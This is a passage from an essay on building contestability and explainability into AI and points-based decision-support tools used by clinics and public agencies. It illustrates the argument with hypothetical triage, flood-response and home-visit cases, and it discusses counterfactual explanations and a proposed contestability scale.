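# Contestability and explainability as design requirements for AI decision support in communities

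## What do contestability and explanation mean when a system only advises?

A decision-support system is software that scores, ranks or recommends while a person or an official body formally makes the decision. Clinics use such systems to sort referrals, public agencies to choose which cases or districts get attention first, and community groups to find where pollution or illness concentrates. A system is explainable if people can learn how it works and why it gave a particular result. It is contestable if the people it affects can challenge that result, or the system's design, and get a real reconsideration. Much of the legal and philosophical writing on both properties assumes a fully automated decision, such as a computer refusing a loan without a human looking at the application. Advice is harder to deal with because the outcome comes partly from the software and partly from whoever acted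 on it.

### One referral, from the letter to the appointment

A hypothetical clinic receives more referrals to a specialist than it can handle promptly. Its software gives a referral three points for unexplained weight loss, two for pain that wakes the patient at night, two for an age over 60, and one for a repeat visit with the same complaint. It recommends an appointment within two weeks for referrals with five points or more, and the ordinary queue, which takes four months, for the rest. A nurse sees the points next to the referral letter and makes the booking.

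A 54-year-old woman goes back to her family doctor with pain that wakes her at night. She has also lost weight. The doctor mentions the weight loss in the referral letter but leaves the box for it on the form empty, and the software counts only the boxes. She gets three points instead of the six a complete form would have given her. The nurse, who has forty referrals to book that morning, glances at the software's recommendation and puts her in the ordinary queue.

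The score rested on an incomplete form, and the nurse had the missing fact in front of her and did not use it. If the woman challenges only the score, the clinic can reply that the score is advice and a professional decided. If she challenges only the nurse, the clinic can reply that the nurse followed the tool. She needs to be able to challenge both. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe the same problem: a person may misuse good predictions, and may also use discretion to make up for bad ones. They then set aside cases where a person and a system both shape the decision, and build their theory for full automation, an assumption they admit is unrealistic in many domains. Their theory is therefore underdeveloped for the mixed cases that clinics and agencies mostly handle.

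The nurse's involvement may not be a sufficient safeguard. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) points out that a human at the end of the chain may protect nobody without the authority or ability to use more information than the system supplied. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint article on clinical AI, warns that a nominal human checkpoint can satisfy procedure while leaving the algorithm's influence largely unchanged. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (Yu, 2026) adds that clinicians need a real opportunity to understand a recommendation and reverse its consequences. The nurse in the example had the information and the authority but lacked the time.

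### Explanation, contestability, participation and community

An explanation is information about how a system works in general (a global explanation) or why it gave one output (a local one). The clinic's global explanation would be the table of points, the cut-off of five and the reasons for choosing them. A local explanation for the woman would list two points for night pain, one for a repeat visit and none for weight loss. She could see the mistake at once from this list, but not from the table alone. The list would not explain why the clinic set the cut-off at five. Alfrink and colleagues want explanations to include a justification, so that people learn why the organisation considers a decision good, and to cover the organisational and legal setting as well as the computation. For a system that advises, this has to include what the nurse saw and how she interpreted it.

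Writers disagree about how much contestability should cover. Huang and Grote define it narrowly, as giving a person information they can use to demand that the decision-maker revoke a past decision about them. They distinguish it from recourse, the steps someone who accepts a decision as correct can take to get a better result next time, and from justifying the model as a whole, which they assign largely to experts. Alfrink and colleagues define a contestable system as one open to human intervention throughout its life, including design and development. A good argument for the narrow definition is that the information that justifies a model for a whole population may be useless to a patient with one wrong form. But that definition leaves out the patient who thinks five points is the wrong cut-off for everybody. The wider definition is more useful for communities, provided that challenges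 to a single decision and challenges to the system keep separate names.

Participation means taking part in choosing, building or reviewing a system, and it may change nothing. Liu and Liu ask institutions to specify before the engagement starts how much influence participants will have, and they warn against describing advisory input as delegated authority.

A community is a group of people who share a place, an illness or a service and who use a system's advice or are subject to it. Nurses use the advice and patients are subject to it, so a tool that nurses can annotate, override and switch off may look open to challenge even though patients can do none of these things. Some groups do both, such as residents who press for a clean-up using a pollution map that ranks their own area. The people subject to a system also include some who have no complaint about their own score. If the clinic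 moves the woman up the queue, somebody else waits longer. Liu and Liu count people displaced within a queue among the affected public, and they propose that institutions publish whom they regard as affected, with reasons, and invite corrections.

### Plain scores and neural networks

Statisticians produce formulas like the clinic's table by regression, fitting weights to past cases so that the weighted sum predicts an outcome. Several of the best-documented disputes over decision support concern scores like this, which involve no modern AI. A neural network has far more weights, and reading them does not reveal why a particular patient scored low.

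If the clinic replaced its table with a network, the local explanation would be harder to produce. But the empty box would still be empty, and somebody would still have to decide what counts as urgent, pick a cut-off and give the nurse enough time. Huang and Grote note that an error can originate outside a model's internal logic, and conclude that the information a person needs for a challenge does not have to describe that logic. Alfrink and colleagues use "AI" to mean data-processing techniques with adjustable parameters, which would include a regression.

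Simplicity does not guarantee openness. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, distinguishes opacity caused by complexity from opacity caused by owners withholding information, and finds that the two have similar effects on the people concerned. A simple formula is as closed as a neural network if the clinic using it never shows it to anyone.

### Why let people object?

The most practical reason for letting people object is that objections catch errors. A patient often knows something the software never received. As Huang and Grote stress, developers establish a model's reliability from its track record, which measures performance across all cases. If the clinic's score is right for 95 patients in 100, the woman still cannot tell whether she is one of the other five. Objections can also improve the system for later patients if its operators treat corrections and appeals as feedback.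 But human reviewers make errors too. Alfrink and colleagues accept that a biased reviewer can produce worse outcomes than full automation, and they recommend measuring how the two procedures compare.

Respect for the affected person is a separate reason to make decisions contestable. The clinic could audit its forms every night, find the empty box and rebook the woman without her knowing. That would correct the error but give her no part in a decision about her own body. Huang and Grote tie contestability to agency, which opaque automated decisions impede. On this view, a person should be able to speak up for herself about a decision that matters to her, even when the score is right.

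Legitimacy also matters. The psychologist Tom Tyler studies procedural justice, meaning people's own judgements of whether a procedure is fair. His *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* divides those judgements into the fairness of decision-making, which includes voice and neutrality, and the fairness of personal treatment, which includes trust and respect. The evidence comes from dealings with the law. *What is Procedural Justice?* (Tyler, 1988) starts from earlier findings that people's view of a procedure influences how they react to its decision, and draws on interviews with 652 citizens who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Tyler's account would predict that a patient who gets a fair hearing is more willing to accept a four-month wait.

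There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this evidence to software. First, *How do the courts create popular legitimacy?* traces the influence of procedural justice most strongly to whether people find courts and judges trustworthy and concerned about them, and less to voice and neutrality. An online objection form with an automatic reply may therefore do little for a clinic's legitimacy. Second, Tyler measures perceived legitimacy, which Liu and Liu insist cannot by itself show that an institution has a right to its power. A courteous procedure may lead people to accept a bad rule.

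### The case for accuracy alone

Someone could accept all of this and still prefer to spend the money on a better score. If the software ranks urgency better than nurses do, each override risks putting a sicker patient behind a more articulate one, and staff can't treat patients while they are hearing objections. Patients may agree. Liu and Liu cite two UK citizens' juries, each with 18 participants over five days, that favoured accuracy over explainability in the health care scenarios they considered. In the standard approach to machine learning, developers establish reliability by testing a model on known cases, and the test works the same way whether or not anyone can see how the model produces its results.

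Before anyone can measure how accurately the clinic's score finds urgent patients, somebody has to decide whether "urgent" means a risk of death, severe pain or the loss of a job. Huang and Grote recall a well-known case in which developers chose a poor target, using health costs as a stand-in for health needs. A model can predict costs accurately and still send care to the wrong people. Liu and Liu similarly argue that the definition of urgency used in referral triage needs a justification beyond evidence that the software classifies accurately. Abiri goes further and argues that people ask both how well a system performs and what right it has to govern them.

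The juries also weighed accuracy against explainability, not against the chance to object. A clinic can keep its most accurate model and still let a patient correct her form and have a nurse review the case. The argument from accuracy still has some force because safeguards can be burdensome. Liu and Liu concede that their requirements may delay beneficial tools and favour large organisations, and that nobody has validated their framework empirically. They would apply a lighter review to advice that has little impact, is easy to reverse and is optional. This seems right, though advice that leaves a patient waiting four months for a specialist would not qualify.

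### How the idea developed

Hirsch, Merced and colleagues (2017), in *Designing contestability*, identified contestability as a new principle for systems that evaluate human behaviour. They were designing an automated tool to assess and train psychotherapists, whose livelihoods could depend on the results. Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019), in *Shaping Our Tools*, applied the principle to expert decision support, including clinical software. They argued that contestability has advantages over transparency and explainability because it keeps professionals actively engaged with the system. Their account focuses on challenges by clinicians and gives patients little attention.

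*Human intervention in automated decision-making* (Almada, 2019) turned attention to the person whom the data describe. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions and a right to contest them. Almada asked whether human intervention should be available only where no human is involved, or also where automated processing effectively shapes what a human decides, as with the nurse who has forty referrals. Almada also argued that the means of contesting must be a requirement at every stage of a system's life, which is called contestability by design. Almada's bare minimum, quoted in *Designing for Contestation* (2021), is that users and third parties can effectively seek human intervention in a given decision. *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (Sarra, 2020) found this insufficient, because a right to contest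 is more than a right to have a human step in.

Alfrink and colleagues (2022) systematically reviewed this work and proposed a provisional framework of design features and development practices, which still needed testing. By 2025, a growing number of human–computer interaction researchers were calling for contestable systems in high-risk public decisions (Yurrita et al., 2025).

### Four tests of agency

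A community's agency is its power over a system that affects it. Liu and Liu distinguish three sources of that power in clinical AI: voice, contestability and exit. They observe that a patient may be able to challenge a decision without having any influence over how the hospital deploys the software. Contestability can be further divided into challenging a single case and challenging the rule behind it. A system can therefore be tested on voice, exit and each kind of contestability, and it can pass one of these four tests while failing the rest.

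*Voice* is influence over what a system is for and the terms on which an institution uses it. At the clinic, patients had voice if they helped settle what "urgent" means before anyone fixed the points. Liu and Liu likewise require input from affected people before the purposes and governing conditions are in place. Tyler (2015), writing about the police, also counts participation in designing policies alongside voice.

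*Case-level challenge* is a demand that someone reconsider one recommendation or decision. The woman needs to find out about her three points, show that the form was incomplete and reach someone who can rebook her. She should not have to prove her whole case at the start. For Huang and Grote, evidence of a serious possibility of error is enough to trigger a review, and the doctor's letter easily meets that standard.

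*Rule-level challenge* is a demand to change the model, its inputs, its weights or its threshold for everyone. Suppose many doctors write about weight loss in the letter and skip the box. Ten successful individual challenges would correct ten bookings but leave the form unchanged. Patients may not discover that they share a problem, so Alfrink and colleagues suggest publicising individual appeals to let people compare their treatment. Patients may also have no one to take their challenge to. Perhaps the supplier chose the points, and a manager who has since left chose the cut-off. Liu and Liu call this an unclaimed decision, meaning a consequential choice that no one clearly takes responsibility for justifying in public. Their remedy includes at least one predefined trigger for formal review that a named actor outside the team running the system can invoke.

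*Exit* is a practical way to avoid the system and still receive the service or protection. Yu holds that a right to refuse is meaningful only where a clinically reasonable alternative exists, and Liu and Liu add that the alternative must not bring unreasonable disadvantages in cost, waiting time, quality or access. If the clinic lets the woman decline the score but puts unscored letters at the back of the queue, she has no practical exit. Even if a nurse reads her letter promptly and without the points, her wait still depends on how the software ranks everyone else.

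## What must be built in from the start?

The woman at the clinic can challenge her three points only if the clinic still has the form and the table of points that produced them. An appeals office that opens a year later can't recover a form that the software has overwritten. Alfrink and colleagues (2022) set out to list what the software and the organisation around it need so that people can challenge a system. Their framework describes these needs in general terms, so a clinic or council still has to turn them into requirements that a supplier can meet.

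### Five features and six practices

Alfrink and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, for work from 2016 to 2021 that mentioned AI, design, and contestability (or a synonym). They kept the papers that discussed properties a builder could act on, followed citations in both directions, and grouped the relevant passages into five system features and six development practices. The sample was small, and many of the papers were not based on tested interventions.

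The clinic can illustrate all five features. *Built-in safeguards* limit what the software can do alone. The clinic could send every referral through a second scoring program that an outside body runs, and have a nurse read the letter closely whenever the two programs give conflicting results. *Interactive control* lets people correct or add to what the system uses. The nurse who reads about the weight loss could tick the missing box and see the score rise. *Explanations* show the woman how the software scored her, why the clinic considers the rule a good one and where she can object. *Requests for human review* let her, or someone acting for her, reach a person who can change the booking and must answer her arguments. *Tools for scrutiny* serve people who may have no case of their own, such as a patients' association that wants to know how many serious illnesses were placed in the ordinary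 queue last year.

The practices cover the whole life of the system. *Ex-ante safeguards* come before development. For example, the clinic could refuse to accept the software until a patient can obtain her list of points and a review. *Agonistic development* gives disagreement a formal place in design instead of pressing for early consensus. The clinic might choose patients at random to argue with the specialists about whether severe pain counts as urgent. *Quality assurance during development* could include a trial on referrals from doctors who write long letters and skip the boxes, which would have exposed the fault in the clinic's system before it harmed anyone. *Quality assurance after deployment* means watching for patterns in appeals and in cases where nurses reject the score. *Risk mitigation* changes the system's surroundings, for instance by teaching nurses that the score ignores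 the letter. *Third-party oversight* might let an auditor inspect weights that the supplier has a legitimate reason to keep confidential.

### A specification

A term like "tools for scrutiny" is too vague for a contract, so the requirements below turn the framework into things a buyer can check before paying. They also draw on American advice from a January 2024 workshop on people's ability to challenge government decisions about themselves. *Challenging the Machine* (2024) is the workshop's report, and the organisers summarised its recommendations in a Lawfare article of the same name.

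1. Notice that the tool was used. The agency tells people, in words they can understand and act on, that a tool contributed to the decision. The organisers also want agencies to notify the public before they decide to adopt such a tool.
2. Stored inputs and model version. For each case the agency keeps the data, the version of the model and the decision rules that applied when the tool ran.
3. A statement of who may challenge. This should include groups and representatives, because a person in difficulty may not manage an appeal alone. Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026), in *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, for example, developed an interface to help social counsellors understand and contest a system that detects welfare fraud.
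4. A deadline for each side. People know how long they have to object, and the agency knows how long it has to answer.
5. A reviewer with authority to depart from the advice. The reviewer must be able to consider facts that the tool leaves out. If the law grants a disability benefit for "medical necessity", the organisers argue, an applicant must be free to show it by other factors than those in the software.
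6. A remedy. The reviewer can reverse the decision, order a new one or award compensation.
7. A route from upheld challenges back into the model. A named person collects them, decides whether the form, the weights or the threshold should change, and records the reasons.

The last requirement may be the hardest to meet. In *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), Alfrink and three co-authors applied the framework to a short concept video about a fictional car that photographs Amsterdam's streets to find rubbish. The 17 city civil servants who watched the video described the real systems they worked with. The city had no provision for using citizens' feedback to retrain its models. Its internal system for reporting software flaws accepted reports from the staff who checked the output, but not directly from residents. Contracts with outside suppliers typically lasted three years, and the city could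 not add a new transparency requirement until the next tender.

The researchers used these interviews to build a model with five loops. In one, a citizen contests a single decision. In two others, citizens directly challenge the system's development or the policy behind it. The remaining two carry patterns found across all appeals back to developers and policy-makers, and the agency has to look for those patterns itself.

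Much of this depends on the purchase contract. The workshop organisers want contracts to require contestability as a core feature, and would not let contractors use trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge. If a council forgets to ask for stored model versions, its supplier may have no duty to keep them.

### One flood, two versions of the tool

Suppose a river floods 2,400 homes and the council has enough crews to pump out and dry 300 a week. A machine-learning tool ranks the households by estimated water depth, the residents' ages and any disability on the council's register. The depth estimates change as new readings arrive from river gauges, and the supplier retrains the model every Sunday on the crews' reports. Each Monday a welfare officer approves the top 300.

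In the first version, the council launches the tool with no plan for appeals. After three weeks of angry calls, it adds an online objection form and assigns a clerk to answer the objections. An elderly man reports that the register has his year of birth wrong. The error is still in the register, so the clerk sees it and corrects it.

A woman's challenge to the result of a council's tool fails because the council did not keep the inputs. She had water up to her waist in her basement flat and suspects that the tool assumed much less. She has photographs, but each new depth estimate overwrote the last, so nobody can tell her which figure the tool used. The clerk runs the tool on the current data, gets an unremarkable rank and tells her that nothing seems wrong.

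A couple ranked 320th on the first week's list. They expected to be near the top of the next list once the crews had dealt with the first 300 homes, but they ranked 900th. A surveyor had measured the water in their house, so their details are known and have not changed. They suspect that Sunday's retraining changed how the model treats disability. Their challenge fails because the supplier has kept only the newest model, so nobody can compare it with the old one.

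A family in a bungalow objects that the tool ignores whether people have an upper floor to live on while they wait. The family needs no stored records to make this challenge, but it fails because the clerk is only allowed to correct data.

In the second version, the council puts the seven requirements into the contract before it buys the tool. A household's rank also depends on other households' data, so each Monday the software saves the whole list with every household's inputs and score, and the supplier keeps the model that produced it. Households receive a text message and a letter with their position, the details behind it and a telephone number. A reviewer outside the team that runs the tool answers within two days. She also controls 15 of the 300 weekly places, so a successful challenge does not take an appointment from someone who already has one.

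When the woman in the basement calls, the reviewer finds that the tool used a depth of 20 centimetres. The reviewer enters 100 and reruns Monday's model, and the flat moves from 1,100th place to 45th. A crew comes the next day. For the couple, the reviewer runs the second week's list through the first week's model, and they come 20th, which shows that the retraining moved them down. This doesn't prove the new model is worse, but the supplier now has to justify the change, and the council can find the other households it moved down. The bungalow family gets one of the reserved places, because the reviewer is allowed to consider what the tool leaves out.

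By the third week the reviewer has upheld nine challenges from people in basement flats. The developers find that the depth estimate stops at street level and correct it for every basement, including those whose occupants never called.

The second version also creates a new risk, because the council now holds a history of people's disabilities and living conditions. In the concept video from Amsterdam, a car discards personal data before transmission so that residents feel less watched. But an agency that deletes everything immediately can't show later what its system captured. One Amsterdam official recalled showing a court exactly which images a real parking-enforcement car had captured, and the judge's ruling was favourable. A sensible compromise is to keep the records until the deadlines for objections and reviews have passed and then delete them.

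### Can contestability be scored?

Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, proposed a numerical measure, the Contestability Assessment Scale. They reviewed 92 papers, using a language model to extract material for human analysis, and arrived at more than twenty criteria, which range from access in several languages to protection against retaliation. For scoring, they use eight properties. An organisation fills in a questionnaire about its own system, and the score is

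CAS = Σ λₚ · (sₚ / sₚᵐᵃˣ)

where sₚ is the number of points for property p, sₚᵐᵃˣ is the maximum and λₚ is the weight. The weights add up to 1, so the result lies between 0 and 1. The last column below gives the authors' points for a deep-learning tool that helps hospital radiologists read chest X-rays.

| Property | Weight | What earns full points | X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | A model that users can understand by design | 1 of 2 |
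| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | End users can challenge, not only experts | 1 of 2 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | Detailed logs that people can consult later | 6 of 10 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | Any safeguard against harmful behaviour | 1 of 1 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | Regular retraining or data updates in response to feedback | 1 of 2 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | An independent external audit | 1 of 2 |
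| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | Ten practical aids, such as deadlines and no fee | 2 of 10 |
| Explanation quality | 0.07 | Top ratings from users on ten statements | 25 of 50 |

The X-ray tool scores 0.551. Clinicians could escalate a disagreement, but patients had no formal appeal, and only IT staff could read the logs. The paper reports 0.44 for a bank's credit-scoring system and 0.32 for a news recommender, its other case studies, but its own points and weights give 0.513 and 0.376.

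They also estimate that a set of "moderately feasible" changes would raise the X-ray tool's score to 0.927. The largest part of that increase comes from full points for explainability, which require a model that is understandable by design, but none of the changes they list replaces the neural network.

The formula has a more serious weakness, because points for one property can make up for a zero on another. A system that allowed no challenges and offered no help with making one would still score 0.81 if it earned full points everywhere else, far above the score of the X-ray tool, which at least lets clinicians object. Moreira and colleagues avoid part of this problem in their formal definition of contestability, which includes the success rate of the stakeholder group that succeeds least often. The scale leaves out success rates and has no question about whether a reviewer has the authority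 to depart from the system's output.

The case studies are weak evidence for the scale. The authors scored the systems themselves, did not name the hospital, the bank or the news platform, and acknowledge that their assessments are subjective. No independent team appears to have validated the scale, for example by checking whether systems with higher scores correct more of their wrong decisions. The questionnaire is still useful as a checklist, especially its questions about logs, but an agency should not rely on the total score.

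### Cost, gaming, delay and empty procedures

Human review takes staff time. If one in ten flooded households objects and each review takes twenty minutes, the council needs 80 hours, or two people for a week. A national benefits agency could face many thousands of cases. The civil servants in *Contestable Camera Cars* expected that a personal conversation in every case would often be too labour-intensive, and one compared the problem to freedom of information requests, where the responsible staff were two years behind.

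Good records can lower the cost. Amsterdam's parking service had already built a web page where people who appeal can see the data on their case, which may settle some disputes before a formal hearing. The workshop organisers add that individual challenges can reveal systemic errors and so save money in the long run, though Lawfare's summary gives no figures. In the case of the basement flats, for example, one correction to the model would make many later reviews unnecessary. But an agency can't count on these savings in its first year, and it has to budget for reviewers before it knows how many people will object.

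People can game the tool when they can change the inputs without changing the facts. A household that learns how much weight the tool gives to disability might falsely claim one. The council can tell each household its own details without publishing every weight, and a crew can check the depth of the water at the door. If the weights are confidential, Alfrink and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party inspect them on behalf of the people affected. This protects the system from manipulation but makes it harder for residents to challenge the rule themselves. A public ranking of need should at least include a list of the factors that count.

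Honest objections can distort a system too. Several of the Amsterdam civil servants pointed out that affluent neighbourhoods report stray rubbish more often than disadvantaged ones and get better service as a result. They worried that tying changes in the system to individual complaints would give resourceful citizens even more influence. The flood council partly avoids this by correcting every basement, not only the nine whose occupants called. But its 15 reserved places could still go mostly to resourceful residents, because only people who object can get one. It would help to have outreach workers visit the worst-hit streets and file objections on residents' behalf.

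The objection that appeals cause delay is stronger in a flood than at a parking office. Alfrink and colleagues developed their framework for settings where a human has time to intervene, and Moreira and colleagues concede that systems with extremely fast predictions need other mechanisms, such as audits after the event. In a flood, the council has days rather than milliseconds, so it can let the crews follow the list while the reviewer works through the challenges, and nobody has to wait for someone else's appeal to finish. A person with the wrong rank may still wait two days in a wet house, and later compensation is a poor substitute for prompt help. Anyone in immediate danger needs an emergency number that doesn't depend on the ranking.

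The last objection is that an agency can have all seven requirements on paper and change very little. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) draws on older research on government to distinguish nominal from effective transparency. Transparency is nominal when an organisation releases information that its audience cannot understand or use. Appeals can be nominal in the same sense. The Amsterdam civil servants said the city often received people's reports but did not act on them adequately, partly because responsibility was split between departments. One said the city readily treats a person who complains as a difficult citizen, even after ten people have complained about the same thing.

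A buyer can test whether the procedure works, even though a specification can't change this attitude in an organisation. The workshop organisers recommend stress-testing the means of challenge with realistic scenarios before an agency uses a system. The flood council could enter a deliberate error in a trial run, such as a basement flood depth measured at street level, and ask someone with no inside knowledge to object by telephone. If the household's place on the list hasn't changed after two days, the council should fix the procedure before launching the tool.

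## What must an explanation contain to support a challenge?

Someone who phones the council to object has to know what to object to, which depends on what the council has told her about her result. Many techniques for explaining software are instead designed to show people how to get a better result next time.

### A refused home visit

Suppose a health service sends nurses to older people's homes to look for hazards and prevent falls. It can't visit everyone, so it uses a points formula with no machine learning. A person gets two points for each recorded fall, one for being over 75 and three for living alone, and the software recommends a visit at five points or more. A woman of 80 with one recorded fall scores three. A clerk follows the recommendation and turns her down.

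The service tells her in a letter that one more fall would have qualified her for a visit. This is a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the output. It is true but useless to her, because she isn't going to fall on purpose and nothing in the letter suggests a mistake. A copy of her record would have shown her that it doesn't mention she lives alone. Living alone adds three points, which would bring her score to six and give her a ground for challenging the refusal.

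The letter offered her recourse, but she needed a way to contest the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) treats the two as counterparts. A person seeking recourse accepts the decision, whereas someone contesting it says that it doesn't fit the current facts and looks for evidence. A man refused a bank loan might seek recourse by paying off a debt and applying again, or he might contest the refusal by showing that the debt belongs to somebody else with the same name.

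Recourse is valuable where people can plan around the rules. Huang and Grote give the example of a job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got them an interview. But the home-visit formula measures need, so the only honest way to raise a correct score is to become worse off. Much of what clinics and public agencies ration is also allocated by need, so contestation matters more than recourse for the people they serve. Recourse advice can also mislead someone whose result was wrong, because it implies that she is the one who has to change.

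The term "recourse" has no settled meaning. Moreira and colleagues list "enabling recourse" as one purpose of contestability, by which they mean a way to dispute an outcome that seems wrong. If a supplier promises recourse, the agency should ask whether that means advice on how to get a better score or a chance to object.

### What different explanations let a person dispute

The service could give the woman four other kinds of information about her three points. A feature attribution gives each input a number for how far it pushed the result up or down. A rule states conditions that are enough to produce the result. An uncertainty estimate shows how firmly the data support the result, and information about the process explains what people did with it.

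| Kind of information | What the woman might receive | What she could dispute with it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Falls +2, age +1, living alone 0 | A missing input, or a factor that counts in the wrong direction |
| Counterfactual | One more fall would have brought a visit | A factor that should not matter, if the letter happens to mention it |
| Stated rule | Nobody with fewer than two recorded falls who lives with others gets a visit | Whether she meets the conditions, and whether the rule is sensible |
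| Uncertainty estimate | Four of ten equally accurate formulas would recommend a visit | Whether the score is reliable enough to settle her case |
| Information about the process | The clerk saw only the total and could not change it | How staff used the score, and who chose the cut-off |

For a points formula, developers can calculate exactly how much each factor contributed to a result. For a more complex model, they have to estimate it. A common method, LIME, feeds the model many slightly altered versions of a person's data and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. To explain a complex model's result with a rule, developers can use Anchors, a method that searches for conditions under which the model almost always gives the same result for similar people.

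An attribution can be correct and still not show the woman that her record is wrong. If the service tells her only that her living arrangements had little influence, she may take this as a judgement about how much loneliness matters. She needs to see the recorded value, "lives with others", next to the attribution.

The last row of the table covers the clerk's part in the refusal, which matters as much here as the nurse's part did at the clinic. Freiesleben and colleagues leave out the clerk's part because they treat a decision as a comparison between the model's estimate and a threshold.

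The person affected must also be able to use the explanation. Moreira and colleagues propose a standard called explanation-level contestability, which requires every decision to come with an explanation that leads each affected person to a challenge they are able to make. Even an accurate bar chart of attributions would fail this standard if the person affected could not read it.

### When should a challenge succeed?

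Freiesleben and colleagues answer this question by distinguishing three decisions about the same person. For the home visits, *y* is 1 if the woman will have a serious fall this year unless a nurse visits, and 0 otherwise. The service wants to visit everyone for whom *y* is 1, but nobody can observe *y* in advance.

- The normatively correct decision is d\* = y. The service visits her if she really would fall.
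- The epistemically correct decision is d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here *x* stands for her true features, p(x) for the true probability of a serious fall among people with those features, and τ for the level of risk at which the service has chosen to act.
- The actual decision is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise, where x̃ is what the record contains and p̂ is the model's estimate.

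If 30 in 100 people like her will fall badly and the service visits people whose risk is above 20 in 100, it should visit her, even if she would have been fine. A decision is epistemically contestable when d̂(x̃) differs from d(x), and normatively contestable when it differs from d\*. In both cases the woman appeals to the service's own aims and threshold, so she doesn't need to persuade it to adopt new ones. Like Huang and Grote's narrow definition, the theory leaves out objections to the threshold itself. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds, but leave those grounds to others.

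Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. Wrong feature values are the simplest. If the model is sound and the woman proves that it would have returned a different result with her true features, the refusal was epistemically incorrect. The service could dispute this only by doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to see the data held about them and to have "what-if" access, which lets them enter other values and see what the model returns.

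Overruling evidence concerns something the model never considers. The woman's eyesight may be failing, and the formula has no points for eyesight. Her score can be correct for the three facts it uses and still be wrong once a reviewer considers her eyesight. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision-maker with the best possible model makes no more errors on average, and may make fewer, when it uses additional evidence. This supports hearing such evidence, but the proof compares using it for everybody with using it for nobody. In an appeals procedure, only people who object supply it, and they supply what helps them. The service is also unlikely to have a model that includes eyesight, so the woman has to explain why hers raises her risk enough to change the decision, and the outcome is negotiated. Some researchers want software to help weigh such objections.

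The remaining kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models, which needs more explanation and comes after the limits of counterfactuals.

### The limits of counterfactuals

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, on 1,000 German credit records. The tree rejected an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for a loan of 1,382. A LIME explanation also indicated that asking for more raised the chance of approval, which almost anyone would take as a sign that something had gone wrong.

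The model may have been right to refuse 1,344 and wrong to approve 1,382, so the rejection was not necessarily the mistake. Another of their examples, slightly simplified, places applicants on a scale from 0 to 1 by their true probability of repaying. The bank wants to lend to those above 0.5, but a faulty model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.20 learns that someone at 0.26 would have got the loan. She has found a real fault in the model, but her own refusal is still correct because her probability of repaying is below 0.5.

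Freiesleben and colleagues call such a decision "somewhere contestable", because the model decides wrongly for someone with similar features. They prove that counterfactuals and Anchors can establish such an error when the explanation conflicts with a sound intuition about how the decision should work. LIME can establish only that the model's probability is wrong for someone similar. Most models make errors somewhere, so an error for someone similar is weak evidence about any one person's decision. The credit example is extreme because the tree was deliberately overfitted, meaning that it had learned the quirks of its training data. It was right for 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right for 70%.

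Huang and Grote reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Every decision has many true counterfactuals, and the person affected may not be given the helpful one. The 80-year-old woman would have discovered the mistake immediately if the letter had said that living alone would have got her a visit. The software chose the extra fall because it counted as the smaller change, and a programmer decides how to measure the size of a change. In one of Huang and Grote's cases, a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant's recorded debt-to-income ratio is too high. Only a counterfactual about that ratio would alert her to the error in the record. Asking applicants to confirm their records is easier than finding the right counterfactual and catches more errors.

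Another of their invented cases shows how much knowledge a challenge can require. A hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that his risk would be low if he ate meat. Linking his diet to fatigue is reasonable because a vegan diet can lead to iron deficiency. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the link doesn't apply to him. To use the counterfactual in a challenge, he has to know why the model links his diet to fatigue and why that link doesn't hold for someone with his illness.

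Counterfactuals are much more useful against discrimination. Huang and Grote consider it sufficient to demand a review if an applicant would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same. Software that generates recourse advice normally omits such counterfactuals because applicants cannot change characteristics like race. The right counterfactual may also be hard to find. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

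Even the right counterfactual may not be enough to support a challenge. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs, and his rejections led to a discrimination lawsuit over the employers' use of personality tests. He would need to know that a better test result would have got him an interview, and to show that his illness explained the result and had little bearing on the work.

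### Opening a review and reversing a decision

The two papers draw the same distinction between recourse and contestation. Both see value in checking the record and favor letting people ask the model their own questions. Neither accepts that a single counterfactual is enough to support a right to contest.

For Huang and Grote, evidence only has to trigger a review. They distinguish this triggering standard from an overturn standard, which requires enough evidence to change the result. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should overturn a decision. This difference explains much of their apparent disagreement about counterfactuals. An absurd jump between 1,344 and 1,382 is a good reason to review the file but not to approve the loan. However, if an error on any similar case were enough for a review, nearly everyone could demand one, so even the triggering standard needs some link to the person's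 own case. The vegan patient's diagnosis provides that link, and Freiesleben and colleagues would classify it as overruling evidence.

They also make different assumptions about the people who run the system. Huang and Grote treat contestation as adversarial, because an institution that admits errors risks damage to its reputation and possibly legal claims. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the decision-maker wants to honour its own standards, and they leave open who should provide evidence and mediate when it doesn't. A health service may want to visit the right people and still dislike reopening hundreds of files, so designing the procedure for a fully cooperative institution would be unwise.

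### Equally accurate models that disagree

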